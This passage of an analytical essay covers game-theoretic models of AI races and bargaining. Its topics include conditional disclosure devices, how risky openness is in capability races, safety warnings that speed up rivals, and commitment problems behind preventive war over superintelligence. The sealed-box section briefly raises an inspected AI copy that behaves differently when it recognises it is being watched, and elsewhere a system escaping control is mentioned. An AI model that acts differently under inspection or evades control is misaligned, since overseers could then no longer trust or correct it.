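In their model, each player submits a device, such as a computer program, to act for it. The device can read the other players' devices before deciding what to do and whether to disclose its owner's information. It can prove facts or withhold them, but it can't fake them. Once submitted, it binds its owner. The players start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible situation is, and they can all see a random signal, such as a public coin toss, in case the deal calls for a lottery. They have no mediator.

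In the example, A's device discloses everything if, and only if, B's device is committed to giving A a share equal to its true chance of winning and to leaving the weak point alone. Nobody then fights, and a strong A gets 0.8 and a weak A gets 0.4, in each case 0.1 more than from war. The main theorem generalises this to any outcome, including any efficient one, that the players could jointly bring about and that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others were set on punishing it. For each such outcome, some set of devices makes it an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by switching to a different device. If one player switches, the others withhold their information from that player and punish it.

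Neither honesty nor commitment would be enough alone. If B can't commit to not attacking, an honest A exposes its weak point and B attacks it. B's AI may have said sincerely that B had no plans to attack, but B changed its plans once it knew where to strike. If B can commit but can't verify A's claims, it could bind itself to give 0.8 to a strong A and 0.4 to a weak one, but a weak A would then claim to be strong. Truthful AI could verify A's claims if B knew that the AI was truthful and well informed, but something else would have to bind the AI's owner to a commitment.

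The theorem also shows only what is possible. Many outcomes can be equilibria, including bad ones, and rivals still have to settle on the same one. Devices that cooperate only with an exact match would fail if two developers wrote them slightly differently, so DiGiovanni and Clifton designed a program that judges other programs by what they would do. It simulates the other program, which may be simulating it in turn, so the process could go on forever. With a small probability ε, the program therefore discloses and cooperates without checking, which ends the loop. A cheat can exploit this, but its expected gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

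### Is the copy the real system?

Reading a rival's program could reveal its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies would read each other's code in full but send out only what each side had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything more, the box would erase its contents.

But B may not be able to tell whether the copy in the box is the system it will face outside. A could submit a harmless version and run another one, or keep extra copies offline until they were useful. A copy that recognised it was being inspected might also behave differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that each side would have to show that the code it shares governs its behaviour, and they leave that problem open.

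Asking the copy whether it was the real system would not settle the matter, because it might honestly believe that it was if A had told it so. If B was inspecting the copy to find out whether it was honest, B would have even less reason to trust its answer. A trusted third party could run the system on its own computers and record which version was in use, but the model was meant to show what rivals could achieve without a third party.

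*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects, more practically, that agents may be unable to reveal their source code and that commitments built by different developers may not work together. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no human institution or AI system had the transparency and commitment ability their model requires. They offered it as an ideal to work towards.

### Where honesty fits among the causes of conflict

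Private information is one of several reasons rational agents could end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* sets out a taxonomy meant to cover every such reason, apart from a few implausible cases. It is part of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a series on conflict between AGIs, which are AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level.

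The list includes Fearon's two causes and prizes that agents can neither divide nor award by lot. Agents may also settle into a bad equilibrium when a better one is available, or miscoordinate, for instance if each binds itself to demand 60% of the prize before learning what the other has done. The last and least likely cause is a fear that the other side will punish cooperation. The list excludes agents that conflict would not leave worse off, such as one that wants its rival to suffer.

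If two agents had already bound themselves to take 60% each, they would still fail to agree even if both announced their commitments truthfully. Clifton also distinguishes between agents that can't prove what they know and agents that can but have no incentive to. If agents can disclose on condition that the other side commits itself, at least one efficient equilibrium always exists, so a lack of incentive is no longer an obstacle. The remaining question is whether conditional disclosure is feasible.

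Clifton gives several reasons why private information might remain even between very capable AI systems. Designing a more transparent successor takes time, and an agent that stops to do it may fall behind, so a race discourages the work that would make disclosure safe. AI systems may also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another. And an agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that a rival could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations of the agent's behavior.

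The table applies these points to the facts that AI rivals keep private. It assumes that the other side knows the AI is honest.

| Private fact | How far honesty reaches | What can still keep it hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Far, because an AI with complete records can report totals and uses | The owner may withhold records, and details could expose sites or methods |
| Capability of unreleased models | Fairly far, for anything the developer has tested | Test results can be ambiguous, and leaders and laggards may both prefer silence |
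| Safety margins | Partway: the AI can list the tests that developers ran and skipped | Nobody may know how close a system is to escaping control |
| Worst deal a side would accept | Partway, if its leaders have told the AI | A rival that sets the terms would offer exactly that and no more |
| Research methods and weak points | Far in principle, since the AI may know them in detail | Owners will forbid disclosure unless the rival can bind itself not to exploit it |
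| Appetite for risk | Not far: the AI can repeat only what leaders tell it | Leaders may bluff, change their minds or not know until a crisis |

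## Can more truth make a race more dangerous?

If these obstacles to disclosure disappeared, honest AI systems could tell each rival exactly how far the others had got. That would have kept the peace in the war example, because B gambled only while it could not tell whether A was strong. But a race can also end in an accident if the winner skips precautions to finish first, and in some models developers skip more precautions when they know more about their rivals.

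### Knowing how close the rivals are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

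The table shows the risk of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A larger μ means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

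Ignorance is safest in every row. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones take more care. Weak teams usually lose, so a reckless winner is likely only when both teams are weak. If teams also know each other's capability, a strong leader cuts corners too whenever the other team is close behind. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. As μ rises, close races become rarer, but pairs of weak teams become rarer faster, so openness grows riskier relative to secrecy.

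Low enmity can reverse the order, as in the last row. At e = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to take every precaution, but only if it knows it has that lead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it secret otherwise. They admit that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement would need.

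An honest AI could raise the risk in this model by giving each team an accurate estimate of only its own strength, which would move the teams from the first column to the second. But real developers already know something about their own strength, so it is more useful to compare the second column with the third.

### How much a small lead matters

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, made room for luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Capability, safety and enmity work as before, and each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level. State A then wins with a probability given by a logistic contest function:

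exp(m × kA) / (exp(m × kA) + exp(m × kB))

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how much a small lead in performance counts. At m = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning regardless of performance. A lead of 0.1 gives A a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 62% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' model.

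Learning the truth about a rival can raise or lower the risk of disaster. With m = 5 and maximum enmity, if two rivals learn that they are equally capable, both choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk is 60%. If they learn instead that one is ahead by 1, the leader chooses 0.98, because it can take the precautions and still usually win, and the risk is 17%.

Only the leader relaxes in this example. The laggard lowers its safety level to 0.25, which does limited damage because it wins one race in five. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports similar behaviour among 338 people who played a race game in pairs. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. The finding was exploratory, and its statistical significance depended on what else the analysis included.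 A reckless laggard is more dangerous if its own tests can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the risk rises as the loser's conduct counts for more.

Whether openness helps on balance depends on m, which measures how decisive a small performance lead is. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only when m is high. With capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes riskier at m = 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65% of races and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%. Rivals who can see that they are level are then tempted to cut corners, because doing so could easily change who wins. If m falls, this temptation weakens and they quickly become more careful, while rivals who know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

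Where openness increases the risk, the increase may be small. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas describe a race that the better performer always wins. For the same capabilities and enmity, they give a risk of about 49% with either kind of information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States thought it was far behind and built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. An honest Soviet account would have revealed this wide gap and might have slowed the race. When the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, revealed a narrow gap, President Eisenhower sped up the American satellite programme, which he had previously given low priority. The first American satellite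 went up four months later. Both cases are about haste more than accidents, so they support the model only loosely.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States spent heavily to build one. On this account, openness is most useful early in a race and most dangerous near the end. AI systems that speed up AI research could make the race more decisive, because they might let a small lead grow.

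In both models, each rival chooses its safety level only once, so nobody can respond to what the others do. Openness looks better when rivals can respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that a firm has less to gain from holding out if firms quickly detect when a rival stops.

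### When a true warning speeds up a rival

A laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its own model can warn the people who could defend against it, but a competitor may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that this unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) described as an effort with Apple, Google, Microsoft and others to secure the world's most critical software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

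A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its programme for giving cybersecurity specialists access to its models. The programme had been running since February, and Ding says it is impossible to tell from public records whether the warning affected OpenAI's timing. Anthropic had also published benchmark results, so competitors could judge its progress without relying on the warning alone. The evidence is clearer that OpenAI responds to news of progress elsewhere. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough outside the company.

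In Ding's model, laboratory A's warning proves that the danger is real but gives no direct information about A's progress. Laboratory B can still take the warning as evidence that A is advanced, because advanced projects find dangers more often. Let q be the probability that A is advanced, given that it has found a danger. After a warning, B gains from accelerating only if it thinks this probability is at least u. If B accelerates, A loses KH if it is advanced and KL if it is not. KH is larger because an advanced laboratory has a valuable lead to lose. A gains b from issuing a warning, minus the effort of checking and preparing it, which varies from case to case.

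If q is above u, B accelerates after at least some warnings. The share is b divided by the following threshold, or all of them if b is above it:

threshold = KH + (1 − q) × u × (KH − KL) / (q − u)

With KH = 2, KL = 1, q = 0.6 and u = 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 / 0.1 = 4. B accelerates after a quarter of warnings if b is 1, and after half of them if b is 2.

B accelerates after only some warnings because neither always accelerating nor never accelerating would work. Suppose b = 2. If B always accelerated after a warning, an advanced A would gain 2 from warning and lose 2 from B's response, so it would not warn. Only laboratories that were not advanced would then warn, and B would have no reason to accelerate. If B never accelerated, advanced laboratories would warn as readily as others. After a warning, B would then put the chance that A was advanced at 0.6, which is high enough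 to make accelerating worthwhile. If B accelerates half the time, an advanced A warns when the expense is below 1, and any other A warns when it is below 1.5. B's estimate after a warning is then 0.5, at which B does equally well whether or not it accelerates.

Unlike in the unraveling argument, silence does not give A away here, because B does not know whether A has found any danger. If b is no more than KL, which is 1 in this example, it is also possible that nobody issues warnings, because each laboratory would fear that B would take any warning as proof of advanced work and accelerate.

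A warning can do more good than harm even if it provokes a rival. Ding proved that voluntary warnings lower the overall risk of an accident if A gains nothing from warning except a lower chance of an accident that would also hurt A. Warning takes resources and may shrink A's lead, so A warns only if doing so makes an accident less likely even after B responds. The guarantee can fail if A also gets publicity, legal protection or a subsidy for warning, or if the warning protects A's own users while B's haste endangers other people.

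In Ding's example, defenders who receive a warning reduce the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, while B's acceleration raises it by 4. Warnings therefore increase the overall risk if B accelerates after more than three-quarters of them. With a threshold of 4, this happens when b is above 3. The risk is lowest when b is 1.5, so a modest subsidy for warnings might help, but a generous one would make accidents more likely.

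Truthful AI could remove A's option to stay silent. Suppose A's AI had to answer honestly whenever anyone asked whether it had found a danger. Advanced laboratories could no longer withhold warnings, so B's estimate after a warning would be 0.6 and B would accelerate every time. Each warning would then add a net 1 percentage point to the risk, whereas a voluntary warning at b = 2 reduces it by 1 point on average. Compulsory publication has the same effect on B in Ding's model.

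A confidential channel to defenders would avoid much of this. Suppose A could also report in secret, but the benefit would fall from 2 to 1.75 because fewer defenders would hear the warning. Some advanced laboratories would choose secrecy, and B would accelerate after only one in eight public warnings. If B accelerated more often, every advanced laboratory would report in secret, leaving B no reason to accelerate after a public warning.

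### Worse off with an honest adviser

A player can even be worse off with an AI that privately tells it the truth. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, construct a game in which a defender either guesses which of two equally likely situations it is in or declines to guess. At the same time, an attacker chooses left or right. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

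| | Attacker chooses left | Attacker chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without help, the defender declines to guess, because a wrong guess would be so bad. The attacker expects this and chooses Right, so the defender gets 3. If an AI tells the defender which situation it is in, the defender guesses correctly, because a correct guess is worth 1 more than declining, whatever the attacker does. But the attacker knows about the AI and switches to Left, which leaves the defender with 2. The defender would be better off if it could convince the attacker that it had no such adviser.

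In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the AI can speak only in public, but it can prove what it says. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker cannot tell which, it launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2. If the AI proves that the defender is strong, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker can then infer from silence that the defender is weak (the unraveling argument), so it launches a major attack and the defender gets −10. The defender now gets −3.5 on average, but it would get 2 if it could commit the AI to silence in advance.

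Unraveling helped rivals avoid war in the bargaining example because a weak side could accept a smaller share. In this game, however, a weak defender has nothing to offer. Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to prove that such cases exist, so the games do not show how common such cases are.

### Ambiguity or speed?

In the collection of papers *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage disagree about whether uncertainty or haste is the greater danger.

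Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody can tell how far rivals have got. States in that position assume the worst, arm in response and may attack before they fall behind. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is harder to observe than a missile force, so she prefers fast, visible development to slow, secret development. She asks for signs such as published test results and how much compute developers use, rather than full openness. She concedes that a state that opens up alone may be at a disadvantage.

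Brundage thinks the pace itself is dangerous because competition rewards developers for cutting corners. He points out that companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for months, but now typically report days or weeks of outside testing. Under their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may each relax their safeguards if others do. Brundage also expected much less time to prepare than Kreps, who put full artificial general intelligence 15 to 30 years away. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

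The disagreement is partly about which disaster to worry about. Kreps worries mostly about wars that begin with a misjudgement. Brundage fears those too, but he gives more weight to accidents, misuse and loss of control. The race models cover only the risk of accidents, so their results are not evidence against Kreps's view of war. Visible progress could make a war less likely and an accident more likely, especially if two rivals learned from published test results that they were level.

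Brundage also supports some transparency. He wants auditors to verify that developers meet shared safety standards, using methods that reveal as little other information as possible. A rival could learn from such an audit whether a developer was taking precautions without learning how close the race was.

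## Why can fully informed rivals still fail to agree?

Suppose each rival knows everything about the other, including its strength, its plans and how much it would lose by fighting. In the final-offer game, that knowledge was enough for peace, because B could offer A exactly what A expected from war. But that game ended as soon as A accepted. Real rivals keep dealing with each other, and one may later be strong enough to demand new terms.

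### A promise the riser would break

Two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. One state is declining and the other is rising, and both know it. If they fight today, the declining state wins with probability 0.8, and the winner takes both prizes. If they fight tomorrow instead, the declining state wins with probability 0.1, and the winner takes only tomorrow's prize. War on either day reduces each side's payoff by 0.2.

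Fighting today is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 to the decliner and 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the riser. To keep the peace, the riser must give the decliner at least 1.4 over the two periods. It can give up all of today's prize, which is worth 1, but it must then give up another 0.4 tomorrow. Tomorrow the riser could get 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 by fighting, so it will concede no more than 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to the decliner, and it attacks because fighting is worth 1.4.

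Both states know they would be better off if the riser could bind itself to hand over 1 today and 0.5 tomorrow. The decliner would get 1.5 instead of 1.4, and the riser would get 0.5 instead of 0.2, so the riser would gain more from the promise. But the decliner wouldn't believe it, because the riser could get 0.7 tomorrow by breaking its word.

Peace fails here by only 0.1, so small changes to the numbers could prevent war. If the decliner's chance tomorrow were 0.2, the riser would concede 0.4, just enough to keep the peace. If war cost each side 0.3, fighting today would be worth 1.3 to the decliner and peace could be worth 1.4. More information would change nothing, since both states already know every number. The example assumes that the riser will grow stronger whatever it does. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have argued that a state that can choose whether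 to arm may decide not to if its rival would notice in time to attack.

### When knowing more leads to war

Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that scholars had focused too much on private information. In models where ignorance is the only obstacle to a deal, a state that knows what its rival would accept always prefers to concede it rather than fight, however much that is. These models fit the outbreak of the Second World War badly. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made larger and larger concessions to find out what would satisfy him. It went to war as it became more certain of his aims. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, he could see no way "of accommodating him".

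Powell accepted that uncertainty affected the timing. Hitler probably would not have pressured Poland in the spring of 1939 if he had known that Britain would stand firm. But in the summer of 1940, after Britain had repeatedly refused to come to terms, Germany attacked it anyway.

Ignorance about the other side also does not easily explain why long civil wars continue, though it may explain why they start. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Fearon observed that after a few years of fighting, each side usually understands the other's strength and resolve quite well.

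### One mechanism behind several kinds of war

Powell looked for a general condition under which fully informed rivals fight. They divide a stream of benefits but can't bind themselves to future shares. Either can use force to lock in a share, at the price of destroying some of the benefits. The share that each could lock in also changes over time. If future benefits count as much as present ones, peace is impossible when

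(what the riser can secure by fighting tomorrow) − (what it can secure by fighting today) > (everything there is to divide) − (what the two sides can secure by fighting today)

In the two-period example, the left side is the growth in the riser's power, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The right side is what the two states would save by not fighting today, 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. The left side is larger, so there is war.

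Powell had already found this mechanism in models of coups, long civil wars, and politicians who make government agencies less efficient to protect those agencies from the politicians' successors. He then showed that it also underlies the three kinds of commitment problem that Fearon described.

The most direct case is preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose two states compete for a prize every year forever, and war destroys a fixed fraction of each prize from then on. Very patient states will fight if the drop in the declining state's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of each prize that survives war, is greater than the fraction destroyed. If war destroys a fifth of each prize, a sudden drop of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

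A first-strike advantage can cause war even between states whose armies are not changing. Suppose two equal states, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 1. Whichever strikes first wins with probability 0.65, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. Striking first is therefore worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to either state, and no division of the prize gives both that much. If A strikes first, it can expect 0.52 and B can expect 0.28. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 0.6 and B 0.4, but B could then expect 0.52 by striking first itself. Powell argues that a state that stops to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the opponent just as economic growth might.

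States may also bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up such territory makes its opponent stronger in later bargaining, but Fearon found that this need not lead to war. If each small concession makes the opponent only slightly stronger, the opponent can ask for a little at a time and never give the other state a reason to fight. War becomes a risk when a small concession would make the opponent much stronger, for example because the territory includes a mountain pass.

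Powell found that the size of a jump in power matters less than which state sets the terms. If the state making demands sets them, almost any jump can cause war between very patient states. If the conceding state sets them, it keeps the benefits that war would have destroyed, so it can tolerate a larger jump. In that case, if war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points can cause war.

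In an AI race, computing power provides both economic benefits and bargaining power. A government that lets a rival buy advanced chips gives up some of the economic benefits of AI and strengthens the rival for the next negotiation. A leader that pauses while others catch up does the same. Either might accept the immediate loss but still refuse the deal because of what the rival could demand later.

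### Prizes that nobody can divide

Powell argued, against Fearon, that a bargaining range exists even when the prize can't be divided. War over such a prize is a lottery that also harms both sides, so both would do better to draw lots at the same odds. In the first example, war was worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, while drawing lots would be worth 0.6 and 0.4. Both states would still do better by drawing lots if they enjoyed gambling, a case Fearon had ruled out.

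If B loses the draw, it gets nothing, but it still has an army and fighting is still worth 0.3 to it, so it has reason to reject the result. Powell compares this to two companies that choose arbitration to avoid the expense of a trial. Arbitration is little use if the loser can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway. He therefore counted indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, which leaves two broad explanations for war between rational states instead of three.

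If the United States and China drew lots for the right to build the first superintelligence, the loser would have to stand by while the winner built it. The loser would have a strong incentive to start a secret project or attack the winner's, and the winner would have good reason to expect this.

### Leaders' jobs and the price of deterrence

Powell described two further routes to war. One is domestic politics. Suppose a state would win with probability 0.6 and war destroys a fifth of the prize. The state as a whole should accept any share above 0.48, and its rival would offer up to 0.68. But the faction in power gets 80% of the state's share if it stays in office and only 20% if it loses office. Its chance of staying in office is 50% if it settles and 90% if it fights and wins. It will then reject any share below about 0.71, which is more than the rival would offer, so no deal is possible.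 The opposition would promise to share more generously after a peaceful settlement, but it can't bind itself to do so. A company head who expects investors to replace them after a slowdown is in a similar position.

The other route to war needs no change in power. Deterrence takes money every year, whereas a successful war might remove the need for it. If two very patient states together spend a quarter of their resources on arms and a war would destroy a fifth, at least one of them prefers to fight. In 1953, President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that the expense of doing so indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. An indefinite standoff over AI, in which each side guards its own data centres and prepares to attack the other's, could also become expensive enough to make fighting tempting.

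### Slow shifts

Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so it draws attention to large and rapid shifts. The political scientist Colin Krainin later showed that slow shifts can also cause war if they last long enough.

In one example, two rivals divide a prize worth 1 every year, and a war would destroy a fifth of all future prizes. The decliner's chance of winning starts at 0.8 and falls by 2 percentage points a year for 35 years, to 0.1. No single year's fall is close to 25 points. Fighting at once would give the decliner 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year on average. After 35 years, the riser could get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year by fighting, so it would concede no more than 0.28 a year.

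Even if the riser handed over everything for the first 35 years, giving the decliner 1 a year, the decliner would get at most 0.28 a year afterwards. If the decliner gives those later years more than half the weight, its average is below 0.64, and no peaceful arrangement is worth as much to it as an immediate war. Both states would have to be unusually patient, discounting the future by less than about 2% a year. But if the same decline took five years, a discount rate of almost 13% would be low enough, even though the decliner would lose only 14 points a year.

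In Fearon's model of gradual concessions, the stronger state gains power only from what its rival concedes, so it can keep its demands small enough to avoid war. In Krainin's model, power shifts whether or not anyone agrees to it. AI progress is closer to Krainin's case, since a leading developer's models can improve without any concession from its competitors. Gradual progress may therefore be less reassuring than it seems, at least to rivals who can foresee the eventual shift in power.

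### Would a decisive advantage invite attack?

Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's theory to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks a country that builds it alone is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive advantage. States that break treaties today can expect to lose trade and military cooperation. That prospect would no longer restrain the leader, so whether it kept its earlier treaties would depend on its goodwill. Delaney adds that rivals could accept another country's superintelligence if the leader could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave them alone, and that they would much prefer this to risking a nuclear war.

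The danger of attack is greatest when the advantage would last. In the two-period example, a declining state with an even chance of winning today would not attack, because fighting would be worth 0.8 to it and the rising state could offer it 1 at once. Suppose instead that the prize recurs every year indefinitely and war destroys a fifth of it. Fighting now, while the two are evenly matched, is then worth 0.4 a year to the declining state. If the rising state will soon be certain to win a war, it will concede at most 0.2 a year from then on, so a patient declining state attacks before that happens.

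*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), divides this prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

| Step | Delaney's probability, given the steps before it |
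|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that sabotage slows American development as predicted. They also imply about a 17% chance of the more dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down. The figures are personal judgements, and Delaney treats the steps as largely independent, although China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate.

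The attacks Delaney considers include hacking data centres, hiring criminals to cut their cables, assassinating researchers, firing missiles and launching nuclear strikes. The most extreme are the least likely. China might hold back because it expected to copy American advances quickly. If AI progressed over months or years, China would have time to see the shift coming and act. If progress were too sudden, China might not notice until it was too late, and if it were too slow, there might never be a decisive lead.

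There may also be no clear moment to act. Delaney points out that the United States could expand its computing power in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. A commenter on Delaney's earlier post expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with its military uses developing too gradually to cause alarm. Another commenter put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, mainly because nuclear retaliation would be hard to prevent.

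The country that is ahead may also be the one that attacks. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, judges war unlikely in all three scenarios it considers. But it finds that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. This fits the theory, because a state whose monopoly is about to end is a declining power and can fight while its advantage is greatest. Eisenhower was in the same position when he considered war, before the Soviet Union had built a large nuclear force.

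### Would nuclear weapons survive AI?

Fearon doubts that AI would shift power far enough to justify such an attack. In a 2025 essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it. A state that led in AI would face the same obstacle, even with a huge economy and swarms of excellent drones.

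To remove nuclear deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The target could deploy decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its movements by coin tosses that no AI could predict. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a state from smuggling a bomb into an enemy city. Fearon concludes that fear of another country winning the AI race does not justify panic or extreme measures.

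In terms of Powell's model, nuclear weapons make war so destructive that a shift in power matters much less. If war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, even a shift from certain victory to certain defeat would not meet his condition for preventive war between patient states. But this assumes that a later war would be as destructive for the leader as a war now.

Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost sure to get its way, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so at almost no loss to itself. Suppose two evenly matched states are competing for a prize worth 1 a year, and a war today would destroy nine-tenths of it. Fighting is then worth only 0.05 a year to each. If the leader later becomes sure to win but would still suffer nuclear retaliation, it can get only 0.1 a year by fighting, so it could concede as much as 0.9 to avoid war. If AI instead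 lets it disarm its rival without loss, it has no reason to concede anything, and the rival does better by fighting now for 0.05. A real government might still prefer to submit, since conquest and destruction are equally bad in the model but may not be in practice. Still, the rival's reason to fight now depends on whether the leader would later face retaliation, so it matters a great deal whether Fearon is right about retaliation.

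His argument still leaves several dangers. He accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to keep, and he mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. States might also have to rebuild their deterrents quickly, which could be dangerous. Nuclear retaliation is a much less credible response to a computer virus than to an invasion, so nuclear weapons do less to deter the milder attacks Delaney lists.

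Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation. The outcome depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more. If he is right, nuclear weapons reduce the commitment problem but make private information about resolve matter more, and that information is among the hardest for even an honest AI to verify.

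### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, points out in the same collection that leaders decide whether to attack based on what they believe AI will do, whether or not they are right. This makes Fearon's argument less reassuring. Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that launched a disastrous war out of desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel much the same, but that they might also have no interest in attacking.

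The two-period example shows how a mistaken belief could cause a war. Suppose the decliner's true chance of winning tomorrow is 0.5, but it believes the chance is 0.1. The riser would concede up to 0.7 tomorrow, so peace could be worth up to 1.7 to the decliner. But the decliner thinks peace is worth at most 1.3, so it attacks.

Such beliefs may be hard to correct. Fearon thinks leaders would be less willing to attempt a disarming strike because they could not test it first, and that an AI's estimate of the strike's chances could be badly misleading. But the state that fears the strike cannot test it either. It has to decide whether to trust its deterrent or act before its rival gains the capability, and a small chance of losing everything may frighten it more than the same chance of success tempts its rival.

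Mueller does not expect leaders to become reckless, because wars between states have been rare in the past eighty years and leaders seldom knowingly take large risks. He worries more about limited attacks that seem low-risk or easy to deny. Threats of punishment work poorly against an attacker who expects to stay hidden, and small conflicts can grow. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military power. He concedes that the American government has little control over such exaggeration, since AI companies have strong reasons to make dramatic claims to investors.

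## Is the race to delegate decisions to AI a commitment problem?

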